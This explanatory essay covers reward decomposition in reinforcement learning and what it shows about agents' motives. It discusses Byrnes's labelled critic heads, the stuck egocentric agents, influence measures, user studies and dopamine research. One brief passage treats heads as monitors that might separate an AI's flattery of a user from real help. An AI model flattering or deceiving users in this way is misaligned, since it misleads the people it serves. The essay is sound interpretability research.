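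*Making Meaning* (Kearney and Oxton, 2019) makes a more general version of this point. Smoke over a forest goes with fire, but the fire may be people toasting marshmallows or the start of a disaster. Knowing what the smoke means requires deciding which it is. Kearney and Oxton argue that a learned prediction can't do this alone, because it blends all the agent's experience of similar situations. A robot can predict that it will soon hit a wall without being able to represent that this is the wall it hit 100 steps ago. They suggest that an agent could make such distinctions by linking its predictions into a model of the world. Someone reading a critic would then have to interpret that model, which belongs to the part of the agent that is hard to read.

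A label also doesn't show when the agent expects a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 8.1 could mean a reward of 8.1 on the next step or a reward of 10 two steps after that. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) gives the example of an agent collecting coins and treasure chests. Separate values show which of the two attracts the agent along a given route, but not when it expects to reach them. The paper's method splits the value by time instead of by source. A designer could in principle do both, but this would require many more outputs.

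An accurate head isn't necessarily informative either. *What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2022) compared two predictors of a signal that switches on for a while and then off again. One rose before the signal did, but its values were slightly inaccurate. The other repeated the signal's last value, so it was wrong only around each change. The second had the lower error, although it never predicted a change.

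They then tested this in the video game Minecraft, with an agent in a 30-by-30-block pen. One learner used the image on the screen to predict whether the agent would feel a wall if it reached out. The other had a single constant input, so it couldn't distinguish one place from another, and its prediction could only drift towards whatever the agent had just felt. Over 250,000 steps, the second learner scored better on the standard error measure. The problem became obvious only when other learners used these predictions to work out whether there was a wall to the agent's left or right. Those relying on the second learner predicted a wall on the left even as the agent turned away from it, yet their error scores were only slightly worse.

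Kearney and colleagues studied whether predictions help the agent, but an observer who wants to know why a plan appeals to an agent also needs predictions that come early. A pain head that responds only once the pain has begun would be useless for judging plans, even with a correct label and perhaps an excellent error score. Kearney and colleagues examined how each predictor had learned by checking whether it relied heavily on inputs whose weights had settled, and this measure separated the two. Programmers could run a similar check on labelled heads.

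A head's output can also be a good guide to an agent's motives but a bad guide to its beliefs. Byrnes has never taken cocaine but is sure that it would cause intense feelings, yet the idea of taking it leaves him almost indifferent. In his model, this is because the predictors learn mainly from first-hand experience and hardly at all from reading. A pleasure head in his brain would therefore output something near zero for the plan of taking cocaine.

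### Ersatz interpretability

Byrnes calls this kind of access "ersatz interpretability", meaning an inferior imitation of the real thing. Real interpretability, in his terms, would let people look at any part of a learned network and understand what it is doing, how and why. With labelled heads, people can only check for things chosen beforehand, such as whether a thought involves eating or something the agent associates with eating.

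Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes how researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a model's internal workings, much as neuroscientists study a brain. They have worked out how models represent some concepts and carry out some simple tasks. But they find a pattern first and interpret it afterwards, and they can get its meaning wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a pattern that researchers had taken to mean "God". Closer inspection showed that it also responded to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God. With a labelled head, the designers choose the meaning first and train the network to fit it, so they don't have to guess what the head is for, but they may still find that it responds to more than they intended.

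Decoding could reveal something nobody thought to look for, but skeptics doubt that it can ever cover a whole model. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a full account of a large model can't also be short enough for a person to grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long. Labelled critics avoid this problem because they don't attempt a full account. The two approaches can be combined, so that a label shows where a plan's value comes from and decoding shows what the plan is.

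Another researcher objected to Byrnes's use of the word "real" and preferred "worst-case", because the most important of interpretability's many parts is whether a method still works in the worst case. By that standard, the short list of questions matters less than whether the answers are still reliable when an AI is doing something dangerous. But a method can't reliably answer questions that aren't on its list.

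If nobody lists a drive, it has no head. This should be rare in an AI, since the programmers write the reward function and can count its parts. They could also train another head on the total reward. If the labelled heads added up to 6 and the total head gave 9, the programmers would know that either a drive was missing or a head was wrong, but they wouldn't know which.

Labeling the predictors in a human brain would be harder. Byrnes used to list a separate drive to feel liked and admired, but he later decided it was part of Approval Reward. He also thinks the brain cells that mark other people as friends or enemies may be among hundreds of small cell groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied. A list of human drives made today would therefore probably have gaps, and some of its labels might be wrong.

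Byrnes has suggested expanding the list to thousands of heads, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary. Most would be for monitoring and carry no reward. They could supply some of the information that the reward heads leave out. In the business plan example, a head that predicted whether the user would later find an undisclosed flaw might separate flattery from help. Someone would still have to think of that question in advance and find a signal to train the head on, which is much harder for a concept like "deception" than for "salt".

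### The single-objective objection

An agent with many values still has to choose one plan, so it must combine the values somehow. If V is the list of values and S is the rule that combines them, someone could object that the agent has one complicated objective, S(V), and that the separate values add nothing. Byrnes raised this objection with a group of researchers who build agents with several objectives.

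This correctly describes behaviour in Byrnes's original design, where S is a plain sum, but not in some other designs. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports proofs that some problems with several objectives can't be reduced to a single reward. In one type of problem, an agent must earn as much of one reward as possible while keeping its expected totals of others within limits. The best way to act sometimes depends on what has already happened, and no single reward based only on the current situation and action would lead to it. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that even where a single reward could produce intelligent behaviour, it is too likely to produce unsafe or unethical behaviour in a very capable AI.

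Byrnes's own reply, which doesn't depend on any of this, is that separate numbers let people inspect V, and also let them change S while the agent is running. A single number can't provide either, however complicated the formula behind it. One of the researchers agreed that it matters when the values are combined. Their agents learn each value separately and combine them only when choosing an action, so he wouldn't call the result a single objective.

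Suppose an agent is choosing between two plans. The first has a value of 1 for food and 6 for approval, and the second has 4 for food and 2 for approval. With equal weights the totals are 7 and 6, so the agent picks the first. An observer can see that most of that plan's value comes from approval. If the programmers decide that approval should count half as much, the totals become 4 and 5, and the agent switches to the second plan without learning anything. If they had only the totals, they could not have made that change or known there was a reason to.

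## From separate values to one decision

An agent with many critic heads can follow only one plan at a time, so it has to combine their outputs. Byrnes's original design adds them up. This gives the right total only if every head predicts what will happen under the policy the agent actually follows. Several early systems did not meet this condition, and some of their agents got stuck because of rewards that never came. Even when the total is right, the head with the largest output may have had no effect on the decision.

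### When the parts add up to the whole

To compare actions, researchers often use a Q-value, which is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and following the policy after that. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of components, R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …, where each weight sets how much a component counts. Let t be the number of steps from now, and let E stand for the average over everything that could happen if the agent takes action a and then follows its policy. Then

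Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ] = Σᵢ wᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗRᵢ] = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a)

The first step is the definition of a Q-value. The second works because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even if the components tend to rise and fall together. Each of these averages is, by definition, the value of one component. MacGlashan and colleagues give the same proof at greater length.

The total reward must be a weighted sum, but each component can be as complicated as the designer likes. For example, one component could be a penalty that grows with the square of a robot's speed. A reward that multiplied food by safety would not split into a food head and a safety head, although the designer could give the product its own head. All the heads must also use the same discount rate and evaluate the same policy, because the expectation E must mean the same thing for each of them.

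MacGlashan and colleagues also caution that when programmers change the weights, as they might to remove a motive, the heads' estimates are still based on the old policy. The new totals therefore don't show what to expect once the agent has adapted. For example, an agent might have been going to parties for approval when programmers set the weight of approval to zero. Its food head will still include the party snacks in its estimates until the agent has learned to stay at home.

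### The agent that waits forever

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes egocentric planning, a common way of breaking the shared-policy condition. Programmers train each head on the best possible future for its own reward, as if that reward alone determined every action the agent took from the next step on.

Suppose an agent has two goals worth 1 each but can reach only one of them, because reaching either ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9. If the agent takes a goal now, that goal's head has a value of 1 and the other head has a value of 0, for a total of 1. If the agent waits a step, each head has a value of 0.9, because the agent could take that head's goal next. The total for waiting is 1.8, so the agent waits. The same values apply at every step, so the agent waits forever and gets no reward, although each head keeps predicting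 one. The true value of waiting once and then taking a goal is 0.9, which is less than the value of taking a goal immediately.

Laroche and colleagues call such a situation an attractor. They compare it to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. But the agent here gets stuck because waiting scores higher than taking either goal, so breaking ties at random would not help. This can happen even when the goals are unequal. If the second goal were worth 2, taking it would score 2 and waiting would score 0.9 × (1 + 2) = 2.7. An agent with two such goals gets stuck whenever γ times the sum of their values is more than the larger value. For equal goals, that means any γ above 0.5, and designers usually set γ much higher.

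Adding up the value of each head's best future gives too high a total wherever different actions are best for different heads, because the agent cannot follow all of those futures at once.

This also happens in trained agents. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues trained an egocentric agent on a small grid that contained cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. In the square just below the treasure, the agent moved right, into a wall, and stayed there until time ran out. The separate values showed that this was because taking the treasure would end the game and rule out the gold, so the gold head predicted extra reward for every move except the one that took the treasure. But the agent never went for the gold, so an observer who read the gold head would have understood why it stayed but mispredicted what it would do.

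### Training the heads on the same future

Russell and Zimdars (2003) found in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an agent does worse than it could when each of its parts learns by Q-learning, which assumes that the next action will be the best one for that part's own reward. The agent can reach the best overall policy if each part instead learns by Sarsa, which uses the action the agent actually takes next.

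Laroche and colleagues compared egocentric planning with two alternatives. In agnostic planning, each head learns what would follow if the agent acted at random. In empathic planning, each head learns what would follow if the agent always took the action with the highest total. In the example with two goals, the methods give these values, assuming that the agent takes the first goal when there is a tie:

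| Method | Waiting: first head | Waiting: second head | Waiting: total | Taking a goal: total | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1 | Wait |
| Agnostic | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1 | Take a goal |
| Empathic | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | Take a goal |

Agnostic heads don't create attractors, because they all evaluate the same policy and their values add up correctly. But the agent doesn't follow that policy. In the table, both agnostic heads predict some reward from waiting, although the agent will only ever collect the first of these rewards. Agnostic planning also makes an agent too cautious. An agent that moved at random on a narrow bridge would probably fall off, so an agnostic agent avoids bridges it could cross safely.

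An agent can still play very well with agnostic heads, so good play does not prove that the heads describe what the agent will do. In 2017, Harm van Seijen and colleagues used agnostic heads in a system for Ms. Pac-Man, which Laroche and colleagues rank among the hardest Atari games. The system split the game into hundreds of small tasks, learned them in parallel and beat the game.

Empathic heads are the most useful to an observer because they predict the results of the agent's own choices. Laroche and colleagues proved that the total converges to the best possible one if every head has access to the whole situation. Juozapaitis and colleagues used essentially the same method and proved that each separate value also becomes correct, at least when the problem is small enough to store every value in a table. They calculated the true values on their grid and found that this method's errors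 shrank almost to zero, while the egocentric heads' errors stayed large. Byrnes's design also meets the shared-policy condition, because all its heads learn from what the agent goes on to do.

Laroche and colleagues tested the methods in Pac-Boy, a simplified maze game where each fruit is worth 1 point and each ghost −10. Each fruit location had its own head. With γ at 0.9, the egocentric agent went to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, it played almost perfectly, but it gave distant fruit so little weight that a small amount of random noise in the rewards could hide it. The agnostic agent rarely ate all the fruit. The empathic agent played almost perfectly with γ at 0.9, and it did better than the egocentric agent with γ at 0.4 even when the noise in its own rewards had 100 times the variance. The method worked even though the proof didn't apply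 to this game, where each head had only the agent's position and its own fruit as input.

Sarsa also has a weakness, because its values include the results of the random actions that agents usually take to explore during training. The strategy-game agent in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* learned this way. Its heads predicted large penalties for damaging friendly forts, even when it was attacking an enemy and would attack a friend only if it had no other option. The predictions were right for the agent in training, which sometimes hit its friends by accident, but wrong for the finished agent, which no longer explored.

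### A large value can decide nothing

Suppose the agent from the previous section, which chooses between two plans based on food and approval, also has a comfort head, and both plans are equally comfortable.

| Head | Plan A | Plan B | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Food | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Approval | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Total | 57 | 56 | +1 |

Comfort supplies 88% of plan A's value but plays no part in the choice between A and B. Without the comfort head the totals would be 7 and 6, and the agent would still pick A. Without the approval head they would be 51 and 54, and it would pick B. A head's share of the total shows where a plan's value comes from, while its influence is how much the decision would change without it. (Comfort may still have mattered earlier, if the policy has learned to propose only comfortable plans.)

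Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. It can be too long to take in when there are many heads, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. This is the smallest set of heads favouring the chosen action whose combined advantages outweigh all its disadvantages. In the table, the action's only disadvantage is 3 for food, and its advantage for approval is enough to outweigh that. The minimal explanation also lists the main disadvantages to show why each advantage in the set is needed.

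The answer depends on which alternative the observer has in mind. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, trained a robot arm to pick up cubes in a set order of colours, with one head for colour and one for shape. In one scene it chose a point on a blue cube, with values of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape. Colour was the larger value, and it does explain why the robot didn't choose a red cube with values of 0.017 and 0.745. But the closest competitor was another point on a blue cube, with values of 0.577 and 0.426. Compared with that point, the chosen one was slightly worse for colour and won because of shape. (Lu and colleagues print this difference in shape as −0.09, but the values they list give +0.09.)

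Comparing alternatives is harder when they blend into each other, like the possible angles of a steering wheel. For this case, MacGlashan and colleagues define a component's influence as the distance between the best action with that component and the best action without it. Working this out exactly would mean training a new agent without the component, so they estimate it from a single small step of improvement:

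Iᵢ = λ‖∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Here a is the action the agent chose, Q₋ᵢ is the total without head i, and λ is the size of the step. ∇ is the slope of the value, or how fast it rises as the action changes slightly, and the double bars turn a slope in several directions into a single number. Since the two totals differ only by head i's weighted output, the formula measures how steeply that output changes around the chosen action. A head that outputs 50 for every action has a slope of zero and so no influence. A head's share is its influence divided by the sum of all the heads' influences.

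This measure takes little compute, but it covers only small changes, so it can miss a head whose removal would lead the agent to do something completely different. It is also uninformative when there are only two heads and the agent has found the best action between two extremes, because the two weighted slopes then cancel exactly and the measure gives each head half the influence, whatever its output.

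With more heads, the measure can show when an agent's priorities change. MacGlashan and colleagues followed a simulated two-legged robot over an obstacle course. For most of the run, forward progress had more influence than the penalty for falling. The penalty had more influence briefly when the robot was about to fall into a pit, and again later when it met an obstacle it couldn't get past. The researchers concluded that the robot preferred standing still to falling if it couldn't move forward.

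### What separate values have revealed to programmers

The system that produced these results, SAC-D, adds separate heads to soft actor-critic. Its first version did significantly worse than ordinary soft actor-critic on eight simulated control tasks. Soft actor-critic trains two copies of its critic and uses the lower estimate, because critics tend to overestimate. The first version of SAC-D took the lower estimate for each head separately. Suppose one copy gives 3 for food and 5 for approval, and the other gives 5 and 2. The totals are 8 and 7, so soft actor-critic would use 7. Taking the lower value for each head gives 3 + 2 = 5, which is far too pessimistic. The corrected version uses all the heads from whichever copy has the lower total.

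They also added a method that stops large errors in one head from dominating the training of the shared network. With both changes, SAC-D scored slightly better than the undivided algorithm on average, though its results varied more. With only the first change, it did about as well on most tasks but much worse with a simulated four-legged robot. Training runs with this robot rarely ended early, so the critic's heads had few examples of early endings to learn from and made very large errors when one occurred. An undivided critic may be less affected because some of the errors cancel out in the total.

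The second change slowed training much more than the first. On the obstacle course, the undivided algorithm completed 174 training steps a second, SAC-D with only the first change 142, and the full version 26. Separate heads alone therefore slowed training by about 18%, more than the few percent that Byrnes guessed, although these networks were very small. Most of the remaining slowdown came from an extra calculation at every step, which the researchers think they could make more efficient.

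In return, the separate values helped them find three faults that a single number would have made hard to see:

- In a game about landing a spacecraft, the prediction of the landing reward went flat just after touchdown. The game waits for many steps before it confirms a landing, and nothing the agent could observe changed in the meantime. When the researchers added a timer to the agent's inputs, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards over the last 25 steps rose from 0.52 to almost 1.
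- In the same game, the crash head sometimes gave positive values, although crashing brings only penalties. The researchers made positive values impossible. The agent played no better, but its values became easier to interpret.
- On the obstacle course, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, and the robot learned to stand still. The researchers cut the weight of the penalty to a hundredth of its normal value and then slowly raised it again. The robot made significantly more progress early in training.

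Juozapaitis and colleagues found a more serious case of impossible signs in an egocentric agent, where some penalty heads gave huge positive values. The training algorithm had produced small positive errors early on, and these grew because the heads were learning from their own predictions. A total value can be positive or negative, so the same error would have been much harder to notice in an undivided critic.

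Their most relevant result for reading motives also comes from the landing game. Designers often add small rewards to guide learning, in this case for flying slowly and getting closer to the landing pad. The reward differences showed that these guiding rewards determined nearly all the trained agents' decisions, even close to the ground, and that the crash penalty hardly mattered. Someone watching the agents land safely and reliably would naturally have thought they were trying not to crash. MacGlashan and colleagues also found that guiding rewards kept a large influence throughout training in this game. An agent like this might behave quite differently somewhere that flying slowly towards the pad was unsafe. Although the game is simple, it shows that separate values can reveal a motive that is not apparent when an agent behaves well.

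### Whether people understand agents better

These discoveries came from experts examining their own agents. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people with no training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group also saw bars showing the agent's separate values for each option, a second saw maps of the parts of the game that most affected those values, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

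The people who saw the bars gave significantly better descriptions than those who didn't, but only the group that saw both bars and maps did significantly better than the group that saw neither. This is consistent with a limitation of separate values. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that they don't show which features of a situation produced them. All eight people who noticed that the agent's values exaggerated the danger to friendly forts had seen the bars.

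The bars did not consistently help people predict the agent's next move. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved during the session. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both kinds of explanation predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. Some people with both said they had too much information to consider, while people with neither often guessed right using a simple rule, such as that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. People saw the bars only after making each prediction, so the study tested what they had learned from earlier decisions and doesn't show how well they would have predicted with the current values in front of them.

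*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested whether people could tell what an agent cares about most, which is closer to Byrnes's purpose. In two online experiments, 127 people studied agents that drove on a motorway and 159 studied agents that played Pacman. Some watched short videos of each agent, and others saw still images with bars showing the agent's separate values. They then judged which of two rewards, such as driving fast or changing lanes, the agent prioritized.

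The bars significantly improved people's judgements in both experiments. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, which made its priorities hard to tell apart. People who saw the bars judged this agent correctly 44% or 55% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the scenes, compared with 18% or 26% for people who watched videos. Yet in the driving experiment, people who saw the bars were no more confident than those who didn't. The agents' heads were egocentric, so their values could have been inaccurate predictions of what the agents would go on to do, but they were apparently still good enough for ranking priorities.

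The Pacman experiment shows why a person can't judge an agent's priorities from the size of each reward. Normal pills bring the fewest points, but the maze contains so many that an agent trained on the ordinary rewards concentrated on them. The separate values reflect this because they account for how often the agent expects each reward.

The two projects suggest that seeing separate values helps people understand an agent's priorities more than it helps them predict its next move. Both used simple games with three to six heads and simple labels. People in the strategy game already struggled with six bars for each option, and an observer of Byrnes's proposed agent might have to consider dozens of heads, some with labels as vague as "approval".

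### Rules other than a sum

Designers may not want a plain sum, because it lets a large gain in one reward make up for a disastrous loss in another. One alternative is to judge each plan by its lowest value. Suppose one plan has values of 9 for food and 1 for safety, and another has 4 for each. The first plan has the higher sum (10 against 8), but the second has the higher minimum (4 against 1). The language-model method of Tan and colleagues is also more complicated than a sum, because it shrinks the penalty for harm when the other preferences gain enough.

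Each head can still be accurate under such a rule, because it predicts only its own reward under the actual policy. But the largest output now has no influence unless every other output rises above it. In the first plan, for example, the minimum would be the same whether food were worth 9 or 900. An observer should therefore look at the smallest output.

When the future is uncertain, the minimum can also favor a plan that is sure to end lopsided. Suppose a third plan is equally likely to bring 10 of food and no safety, or 10 of safety and no food. Each head correctly outputs its average, 5, so the minimum is 5 and this plan beats the one with 4 of each, even though it is certain to leave the agent with either no food or no safety. To avoid that, the critic would have to predict the minimum of what the agent eventually receives, which is 0 here, but its output would then again be a single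 number with no labelled parts.

Taking the minimum can also make the agent abandon a good plan halfway through. Suppose it plans to collect 5 of food and then 5 of safety. At first the minimum is 5. Once the agent has eaten, the food head outputs 0 because no more food is coming, so the minimum falls to 0 and the agent has no reason to collect the safety reward. To avoid this, the agent would have to keep track of what it has already received. A sum avoids the problem because the remaining 5 still counts in full.

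### The part without a label

Byrnes's model of the brain also combines its inputs by a rule other than a sum, and that rule takes account of hunger, nausea and other bodily states. Even an observer who knew the rule exactly would still have difficulty reading the agent's motivations, because one of the main inputs is a general guess at valence that isn't tied to any drive.

Suppose the nauseated person thinks of ordering a cake. The guess is +6 because the cake was delicious last time, and the nausea takes off 2 because the thought predicts eating. The final valence is +4, so the person orders the cake. An observer could explain the −2 by the eating prediction and the nausea. The +6 is harder to explain, because it may come entirely from the taste of the cake or partly from the praise of the guests who shared it. The predictor learned from the overall valence of past experiences, whichever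 drives had produced it, so its guess, like an ordinary critic's, doesn't show which drives were responsible.

The missing part is likely to be largest for the plans an observer would most want to understand, because long-range planning in Byrnes's model depends mainly on the valence guess. For example, an observer would learn very little from predictions of salivation and goosebumps about why someone is considering a career change.

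In an AI, programmers can avoid this with the separate valence heads that Byrnes recommends. If they can't separate all the drives, they could train one more head on the remaining reward, and that head's output would show how much of a plan's value had no known source.

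## Whether brains keep separate predictors for separate rewards

Byrnes argues that the brain works much like an agent with labelled critics. Neuroscientists can test part of this idea by recording dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that appear to supply the prediction errors from which the brain learns values. If different dopamine neurons carried errors for different rewards, the brain could train a separate critic for each reward. The traditional view is that they all carry the same error, so food, water and company feed into a single estimate of value.

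### One error for every reward

When a monkey receives a drop of juice without warning, its dopamine neurons fire a short burst. If a picture reliably appears before the juice, the burst comes to follow the picture instead of the juice. A reward smaller than expected makes the neurons fire less than usual. Prediction errors in TD learning follow the same pattern. Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer (2017) reviewed decades of such experiments in *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* and judged the evidence for the prediction-error theory overwhelming.

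The size of a burst also depends on how much the monkey wants the reward overall. Bursts are larger for rewards that are bigger or more likely, and smaller for rewards that are delayed or bitter. In one experiment, researchers used a monkey's choices between gambles to plot how much it valued different amounts of juice. The average response of 17 dopamine neurons closely followed that curve.

A macaque has fewer than 200,000 dopamine neurons, yet their endings reach all parts of the striatum and much of the frontal cortex. This looks like a system for sending one signal widely. If it is, the critic it trains has a single output, and an observer could not tell from that output which innate reward the animal expects.

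Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call reward prediction error the most influential account of dopamine bursts but think its original form is probably too simple. One difficulty is that the same food reward can be worth a lot to an animal when it is hungry and nothing once it has eaten.

### A value for each reward, weighted by need

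A critic that learns only from total reward adapts as slowly to a change in hunger as to a programmer's change of rewards. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain instead learns one value for each type of reward, using the same TD update as a critic with several heads, and multiplies each value by the animal's current need:

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

Here V₁ might be the food an animal can expect from situation x, V₂ the water, and m₁ and m₂ its hunger and thirst. After a dry meal, hunger falls and thirst rises, so the animal can switch from a path that leads to food to one that leads to water without learning anything new about either. This is very close to Byrnes's proposal for AI, except that the body, rather than a programmer, sets the weights.

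An animal could also adapt by planning ahead with a world model, or by learning how often each situation leads to every other one, which neuroscientists call a successor representation. Millidge and colleagues think the brain also needs something simpler, because even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their needs. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, their model stored 36 × 3 = 108 numbers, while a successor representation stored 36 × 36 = 1,296. The two performed about equally well. Both still needed some retraining when a different object became the valuable one. Millidge and colleagues attribute this to imperfect estimates, but it may also be because the stored values described what would happen under the old policy.

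Some direct evidence supports weights that depend on need. In one experiment, rats learned that one lever usually brought food and another usually brought sugar solution. Researchers then let them have as much as they wanted of one reward. When the levers next appeared, the lever for that reward caused less dopamine release, even though the rats had not received the reward from it since having their fill. A single learned value for the lever would not have changed until they received the reward from it again. The Reward Bases model reproduces the drop, although Millidge and colleagues chose its weights to fit the data.

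Need seems to affect learning as well as choice. Fish that first encountered a stimulus when hungry later chose it over an equally tasty alternative more often than fish that first encountered it when full. In another study, animals learned while full that a cue predicted food, but their dopamine neurons later responded as if they had never learned it. To account for this, Millidge and colleagues multiply each prediction error by the corresponding need, so a full animal learns little about food. Such a brain would assign too low a food value to any place the animal had visited only after meals.

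### Nineteen neurons from one monkey

If Reward Bases is right, some dopamine neurons should respond more to one type of reward than to another of equal value. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published experiment that could test this. Armin Lak and colleagues had shown a monkey five pictures, each standing for a certain amount of juice or banana. The monkey first chose between pairs of pictures, which revealed how much it valued each reward. Its two favourites were the largest amounts of juice (0.9 ml) and banana (1.5 g). It then saw the pictures one at a time and received the reward 1.5 seconds later, while the researchers recorded its dopamine neurons.

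If all dopamine neurons carried the same error, those that responded most to the best juice picture should also have responded most to the best banana picture. Across the 19 neurons, the correlation between the two responses was slightly negative and close to zero. Noise weakens any correlation in such a small sample, so Millidge and colleagues shuffled the trials for these two pictures 1,000 times and got a higher correlation every time.

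They also analysed each neuron separately. All 19 responded more to pictures of greater value, but in 7 of them the strength of this effect depended on the type of reward. Chance alone would produce about one such neuron. One neuron distinguished clearly between large and small amounts of juice but hardly at all between large and small amounts of banana. It fired less than usual after the best banana picture. That would be odd if the neuron signalled errors in overall value, since this was the monkey's second-favourite reward, but it makes sense if the neuron signalled errors in juice, because banana provides less liquid than the average reward. Another neuron, recorded on the same day, followed overall value whatever the reward was, so a day-to-day change in the monkey's tastes can't explain the difference.

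Millidge and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. Nineteen neurons from one animal are too few to show how common such cells are, and another monkey might be different. With only five pictures, a neuron that responded to a particular image could seem to prefer a type of reward. This explanation is less likely because a statistical model that gave each neuron its own response to each picture explained the data less efficiently than one based on value and reward type.

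Flavour is harder to rule out. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that rats' dopamine neurons fire more when a reward's flavour unexpectedly changes, as well as when there is more of the reward. Some of the monkey's neurons might therefore have carried information about which reward was coming rather than a separate value for it. The monkey recordings also can't show whether the brain weights its values by need, because the monkey was willing to work for both rewards throughout.

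### How mixed neurons can carry separate values

In the simplest version of Reward Bases, each dopamine neuron carries the prediction error for one reward, so an observer could label it "juice" or "banana". Most of the monkey's neurons instead responded to both errors, in different proportions, and a few responded almost exclusively to one.

Mixtures don't destroy the separate information, provided that they differ. Suppose neuron A's response is 0.8 times the juice error plus 0.2 times the banana error, and neuron B's proportions are the other way round. If the juice error is 2 and the banana error is −1, A responds with 1.4 and B with −0.4. Both errors can be worked out from these two responses:

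juice error = (0.8 × A − 0.2 × B) / 0.6 = (1.12 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 2

banana error = (0.8 × B − 0.2 × A) / 0.6 = (−0.32 − 0.28) / 0.6 = −1

Recording neuron A alone would not be enough to work out the two errors, because the neuron would also respond with 1.4 if the juice error were 1 and the banana error were 3. Recording both neurons would not help either if they mixed the errors in the same proportions.

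The brain would not need to do this calculation explicitly. Millidge and colleagues simulated a network in which dopamine neurons received random mixtures of reward signals and sent output through fixed, random connections to neurons in the striatum. The connections that carried predictions changed to reduce the dopamine neurons' errors. With training, the errors shrank, and striatal neurons came to send stronger signals back to the dopamine neurons that sent signals to them.

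After training, the researchers set the need for juice to 1 and the need for banana to 0. The total output of the striatum then almost matched the value of each juice picture and was close to zero for the banana pictures. Swapping the needs reversed the result. The network had learned correct separate values although none of its neurons was cleanly labeled for one reward. The weighting depends on an untested assumption that a dopamine neuron's slow background activity carries information about need while its bursts carry errors.

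A researcher therefore probably couldn't read an animal's motives from one "food neuron". They would have to record many neurons, work out each one's mixture of reward signals from trials with known rewards, and combine their activity. An AI's programmers can avoid this work because each critic head has its own output, even if the network beneath it mixes the signals.

### The salt lever

An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge provides the most striking evidence that animals store more than a single overall value. Rats learned that when one lever appeared, they would get a squirt of sugar solution in the mouth, and when another appeared, a squirt of extremely salty water. They approached the sugar lever and avoided the salt lever. The researchers then injected them with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a condition the rats had never experienced. When the salt lever next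 appeared, the rats went to it at once, before tasting any salt in their new state.

An ordinary TD critic can't explain this, since it has learned only that the lever is bad. Reward Bases can, if the brain has an innate signal for the amount of salt and has learned to predict it. Suppose the lever's salt value is 5. With a weight of −1, the lever is worth −5. When the body runs short of salt and the weight changes to +1, the lever is worth +5. This requires the rats to have learned about the salt while they had no need for it, so need can't switch learning on and off completely.

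The experiment shows that rats remember something specific to salt, but this memory need not be a separate value. A rat with a world model could expect a salty taste when it sees the lever and judge that taste by its present needs. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) also explains the result without separate critics: the body's state changes how attractive a cue is when the animal meets it. In Byrnes's model, one Thought Assessor predicts a salty taste and another predicts that the lever is bad. When the body lacks salt and a salty taste is predicted, an innate rule overrules the bad valence. The salt prediction would then be a labelled head, but it would predict a bodily signal rather than a share of the total value.

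Millidge and colleagues' simulation doesn't help choose between these explanations. They assumed that the rat has a built-in salt value and scaled the results to match the behaviour, so the simulation shows only that their model can produce such a change.

Dopamine neurons' responses to salt itself also reverse when rats lack salt. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), the taste of salty water normally lowers the neurons' activity below its usual level, but in rats that lack salt it causes peaks even larger than those seen earlier for sugar. But a taste is an immediate signal, and the body could adjust its value without any learned prediction.

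Animals don't always adapt so quickly. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes discusses experiments that seem to contradict the Dead Sea salt experiment. In these, rats had to experience a reward in a new bodily state before they changed their behaviour. A brain that always reweighted every value by current need would not require that experience first.

### Food, water and company in mice

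Researchers can record many more dopamine neurons in mice by making the cells glow when they are active and watching them through a tiny lens in the brain. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, did this with thirsty mice and found that 22% of the neurons became active as the mice licked water. About ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was gone and water was entering the blood, 39% became active. Liquid food pumped into the stomach activated 10% of neurons during the infusion and a different 13% afterwards. A neuron's response to water in the body did not predict its response to food at the same stage.

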